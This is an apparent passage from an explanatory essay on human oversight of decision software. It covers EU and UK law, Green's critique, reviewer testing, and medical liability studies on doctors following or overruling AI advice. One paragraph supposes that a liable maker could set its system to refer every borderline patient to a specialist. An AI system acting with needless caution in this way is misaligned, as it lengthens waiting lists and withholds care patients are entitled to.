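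Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in a 2021 study, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 878 Americans who had served on juries past cases along with the program's predictions. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer wording made little difference. When the researchers added striking graphics, feedback and payment for accuracy, participants followed the advice less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth.

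The participants were laypeople making imaginary bail decisions, so trained judges might react differently. Still, the result isn't surprising, because the same warnings appear beside every score and so can't help a judge work out which scores are wrong. A warning about a specific error, such as the program mixing up the defendant and his brother, would be much more useful.

### Article 14 and the British test

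The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit, public benefits, courts and medicine. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

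Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. For some systems, supervising from a distance with a stop button could be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act, unusually for a law, names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act puts the duty mostly on the maker, although much of the cause lies in the workplace. A company can build a clear display and an obvious "reject" button, then sell the system to an office that gives staff ten seconds per case. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into how people use such systems, and to hold both the maker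 and the organisation using the system responsible.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, nobody will know how strictly regulators interpret "effectively".

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does little to define "meaningful", beyond requiring consideration of how far profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone) produced the decision. Ministers can add detail later. European regulators' older guidance, written for the GDPR, requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed denials without opening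 the files would not meet the last requirement.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | UK 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The design of a high-risk system | Each significant decision about a person |
| Main duty falls on | The system's maker | The organisation that decides |
| Asks whether | People can oversee the system | A person did take a meaningful part |
| If the answer is no | The system breaks the law | The decision is usually lawful, with a right to contest it |

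One advantage of the British approach is that it mostly permits automated decisions with safeguards, so a company can admit that software decides. Where the law forbids automated decisions, a company that wants them has a strong reason to hire someone to approve whatever the software recommends. A company under the British approach may still prefer a token reviewer if the safeguards are expensive. Neither law specifies how many of the system's mistakes a reviewer should catch. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU court did at least consider what happened in practice, by examining how strongly banks relied on a score.

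### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks most rules requiring human oversight make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that people be able to override it, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Citing evidence of automation bias and poor decisions about when to override software, he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by giving a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person who was supposed to be checking.

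Human review of a program's output could catch errors and still do harm. Suppose officials working alone get 4 cases in 100 wrong, while a program gets 6 wrong. Officials who review the program's output catch 1 of its errors and introduce none, which leaves 5. That is better than letting the program run alone. But if the agency bought the program only because officials would check its output, the plan for human review has raised the number of errors from 4 to 5.

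Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would be slow, and it could delay systems that perform better than the officials they assist, as the bail and lending studies suggest some do. An agency could reduce the delay by running the software alongside ordinary decisions for a few months, without letting it affect anyone.

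Defenders of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still argue that it comes from badly designed jobs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The Allegheny call workers, who often resisted wrong scores, could see the family's records and could usually depart from the score. The Cigna doctors, if the allegations are true, could approve a claim but didn't look at the facts. The nursing-home appeals support the same argument, since insurers reversed nearly all the denials that were appealed.

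Time and authority make good review possible, but an employer still has to check that it happens. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to measure how many the screeners miss. An insurer could similarly put 50 wrong denials and 50 correct ones into a doctor's queue, stopping any that she approves before they reach a patient. If she reverses 40 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones, her review is improving the decisions, but if she approves all 100, it has no effect. Without the correct denials, a doctor who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

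Counting how often reviewers agree with the software cannot replace such a test, because Legion's software would meet the threshold Utah set for it even if a doctor agreed with everything without reading it.

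## Who answers when the advice is wrong?

Suppose the gentamicin software recommends too high a dose, the doctor accepts it, and the patient loses his hearing. He could sue the doctor or her hospital, or he could sue the company that made the software. He would have to prove different things in each case.

A claim against the doctor is usually for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that in both the United States and Germany, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The court judges breach by asking what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. American juries decide this after hearing from experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on an independent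 expert. A doctor can be wrong without being negligent, so the patient will probably lose if most competent doctors would have accepted the dose.

A patient can base a claim against the company on product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the patient doesn't have to show that the company was careless. But one wrong answer may not prove a defect. If the company accurately states that its software gets 5 doses in 100 wrong, a patient who received a wrong dose may have a weak case.

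When software only advises, liability for errors has tended to stay with the professional. The company can point out that a doctor saw the recommendation, was free to reject it, and made the final decision. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper about Britain and Ireland, reports that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Some American courts have treated software as information or a service, which puts it outside product liability. The FDA's exemption for decision support may also help makers, who can argue that a doctor able to check the basis of a bad recommendation should have done so.

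A doctor's mistake is often easier to prove than a defect in a machine-learned model. An expert can read the patient's notes and say what the doctor should have done. To find a defect in the model, the expert may need training data and test results that only the company has.

### Which decisions expose the doctor?

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out when American negligence law would probably make a doctor liable. In their example, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. They varied whether the advice follows standard care, whether it is right for this patient, and whether the doctor accepts it.

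| System recommends | For this patient, the advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Accepts | Unharmed | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Accepts | Harmed | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Accepts | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No |
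| Non-standard care | Wrong | Accepts | Harmed | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

The patient comes to harm in four of the eight cases, but the doctor is liable in only two, both times after giving non-standard care. A doctor who always gives standard care is never liable, whatever the system recommends.

This can be bad for patients. Suppose a system recommends non-standard care for 100 patients and is right about 80. If the doctor accepts all the advice, 20 patients come to harm and all 20 could sue her successfully. If she rejects it all, 80 come to harm and none has a good claim. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the three lawyers' conclusion that the "safest" way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". But a doctor who uses it that way ignores its advice whenever it could improve on usual practice.

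The grid simplifies the law. Competent doctors often disagree about what standard care is, and a doctor may be able to justify departing from it. Standard care can also change, and MedTech Dive reports that Price and colleagues thought AI might eventually become part of it. According to HealthExec, they expected courts to accept AI advice as a defence for non-standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it.

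### What mock jurors think

Experiments suggest that jurors may already hold it against a doctor if she rejects the advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave American adults one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case in March 2020. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a lower rating suggests a greater risk of liability.

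Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to Germany. They included 248 German doctors because German courts appoint doctors as experts.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard care, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard care, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
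| Non-standard care, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

As the grid predicts, participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. The grid also predicts that a doctor is safe after rejecting non-standard advice, but not after accepting it and harming the patient. But participants in 2020 rated accepting non-standard advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in the later surveys the two ratings were about equal. Giving standard care therefore protected the doctor less when the system had recommended something else.

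Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another, so their ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts. About a third of those who finished the 2020 survey failed comprehension questions, but including them changed the results little. The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among Americans, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. By then, even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale.

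Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of a different mistake, in which a radiologist overlooks something on a scan. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

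In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that do contain a problem, only a third sided with the patient. Knowing this rate may have reminded them that a scan can be hard to read.

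### Why disagreement is risky

In a lawsuit, jurors see only the case in which overruling the software went badly. Suppose software flags 100 scans for possible bleeding, and four of the patients are actually bleeding. A radiologist who examines the scans carefully clears the 96 patients who aren't bleeding and catches three of the four bleeds. The fourth patient sues, and the jury hears that the software was right and she overruled it. She could have avoided the lawsuit by ordering another scan for all 100 patients, although 96 of them didn't need one.

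Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, describes the radiologist's problem in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If radiologists defer to the AI for this reason, patients have to go through extra tests, and everyone pays for them. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives a similar example from thyroid care, in which a specialist sees a harmless cyst on an ultrasound but the software flags it as probable cancer. If he accepts the flag, the patient may have needless treatment. If he overrules it, he has to document his reasons, reassure a worried patient, and take the risk that the software was right.

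Bernstein's team tested whether radiologists could reduce the risk by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a study published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand.

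Reading every scan twice takes time. Liu's review and Everett's trial also suggest that the reading order that looks best to a jury may not be the most accurate. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

A doctor whose system recommends non-standard care may have no safe choice. If the patient comes to harm after she accepts the advice, an expert witness can say that she departed from accepted practice, whereas if harm follows her rejecting it, the patient's lawyer can say that she had been warned.

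### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an accident happens, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system. This can happen without anyone planning it, because reporters and officials may find it easier to see what the operator did than what a designer decided years earlier.

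One of Elish's examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was in control.

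Later events support much of Elish's account. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but they did charge Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

But Vasquez had more control than a pure crumple zone would have. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, since drivers could be expected to lose concentration in a car that nearly always drove itself. Vasquez and Uber both contributed to the death, but only Vasquez was convicted, while Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family.

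Elish also describes a case in which the maker did get blamed. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not tell that an overdose had happened unless a patient complained of pain, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the software.

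Doctors who use decision-support software fall somewhere between Vasquez and these technicians. A doctor may have ten seconds to check a recommendation that would take ten minutes to check properly. She can show this afterwards only if the hospital has recorded what the software displayed and how many cases she had to handle that day. A copy of the current software may not help, since the company may have changed it several times before the case reaches court.

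### Makers who accept liability

If software takes over a decision, its maker could also take over the liability. Michael Abràmoff, whose company makes the retinal-screening system IDx-DR, has argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should be liable for the output when clinics use the systems as intended. The American Medical Association has held a similar position since 2019. The staff who photograph a patient's eyes are not qualified to judge the result, so it would make little sense to hold them to an eye specialist's standard. Abràmoff's company carries malpractice insurance to cover this liability, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, also has malpractice cover.

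Even with such a promise, a clinic would still be responsible for testing a patient whom the system was not designed for, or for failing to pass on a referral. A company that accepts liability also does not necessarily have to pay everyone who receives a wrong result. A patient whose eye damage IDx-DR missed might still have to show that the software was defective or the company careless, and the company could reply that it had disclosed the error rate.

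A maker that pays for its system's errors has a strong reason to reduce them, and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the system. It may also become overcautious, as radiologists do. For example, it could set the software to refer every borderline patient to a specialist, which would lower the maker's risk but lengthen the specialist's waiting list.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue a maker that has promised nothing. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that makers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Makers are also liable for defects they introduce in a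 later update, or fail to fix with a safety update, while the software remains under their control.

The new rules also make it easier to prove a defect. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

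For advisory software, the most important rule may be that another person's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. In the gentamicin example, suppose the software was defective and the doctor should have noticed that the dose was too high. The patient could claim full compensation from the maker, which could then try to recover a share from the doctor or her hospital. The patient could still sue the doctor for negligence.

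The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone denied a bank loan because of a faulty score. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Dosing software that a hospital bought in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules in 2027 if the supplier replaces the model inside it, but presumably not if the supplier only changes the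 colour of a warning.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by the same date. Jones Day reports that by June 2026 several countries, including Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania, had published draft laws that their parliaments still had to pass. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, also from June, found that many states were making little progress. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company and has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

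### Is there a duty to use a better system?

A doctor might also have to answer for never asking a decision-support system for advice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed this problem in *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance* (1986), during the era of expert systems. People are normally not to blame for failing to act on something they couldn't have known. Better information technology removes that excuse because it lets them find out more. If a reliable diagnostic program is cheap and available, a doctor who misses a disease it would have caught can no longer say she did all she could.

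An American court reached a similar conclusion in 1932, after two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a doctor might be negligent for not using a good system even if most of her colleagues don't.

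The tug owners had a duty to listen to the forecast, but not necessarily to obey it. Similarly, Dennett's argument most directly supports a duty to consult the system. A duty to follow it requires the further claim that a doctor who used her own judgement instead would make more mistakes than she prevented. Dennett came close to making this claim in a 2015 essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* He wrote that diagnostic systems were becoming provably more reliable than any human, and asked readers whether they would want their doctor to overrule one when choosing a life-saving treatment.

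Advisory Board (2026) summarises an article that argues against having physicians work alongside AI at all. Among other evidence, the article cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in about 16% of 302 cases.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but think doctors must remain responsible for treatment decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their argument, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October. They say treatment often has no single correct answer, because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Departing from the technically correct answer can be good medicine, but then someone has to be accountable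 for the result. They add that a doctor who will be accountable weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

Their point about risks is persuasive. Suppose gentamicin gives a patient the best chance of clearing an infection but carries a small risk of permanent hearing loss. A violinist may prefer a slightly less effective antibiotic, and better estimates from the system would not make that choice wrong. But the choice is more the violinist's than the doctor's, and she could in principle enter her preference into the software.

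Parsons and Rodman's claim that having something to lose improves decisions is open to doubt. Baird's radiologists have plenty to lose, so they might order scans that patients don't need. Judges facing re-election also jailed more high-risk defendants, to little effect. The software has nothing to lose, but its maker does if the law makes it pay for errors. Parsons and Rodman might reply that a doctor has more than money at stake, since the doctor may have to face the patient again.

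They also write that the doctor's ownership is real only if she "still reasons about the decision", a condition that many workplaces don't meet. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors signed denials without reasoning about them. Holding a doctor responsible in those circumstances would make her a moral crumple zone.

Dennett's view and theirs are compatible in the violinist's case, where the doctor should consult the system about the risks and then help the patient choose. They conflict when the goal is clear. If a patient with sepsis simply wants to survive, and a system with a better track record than the doctor's recommends one drug over another, the patient's values give the doctor no reason to pick the other drug. To justify picking it, she would need relevant information that the system lacks, such as an allergy missing from the patient's chart.
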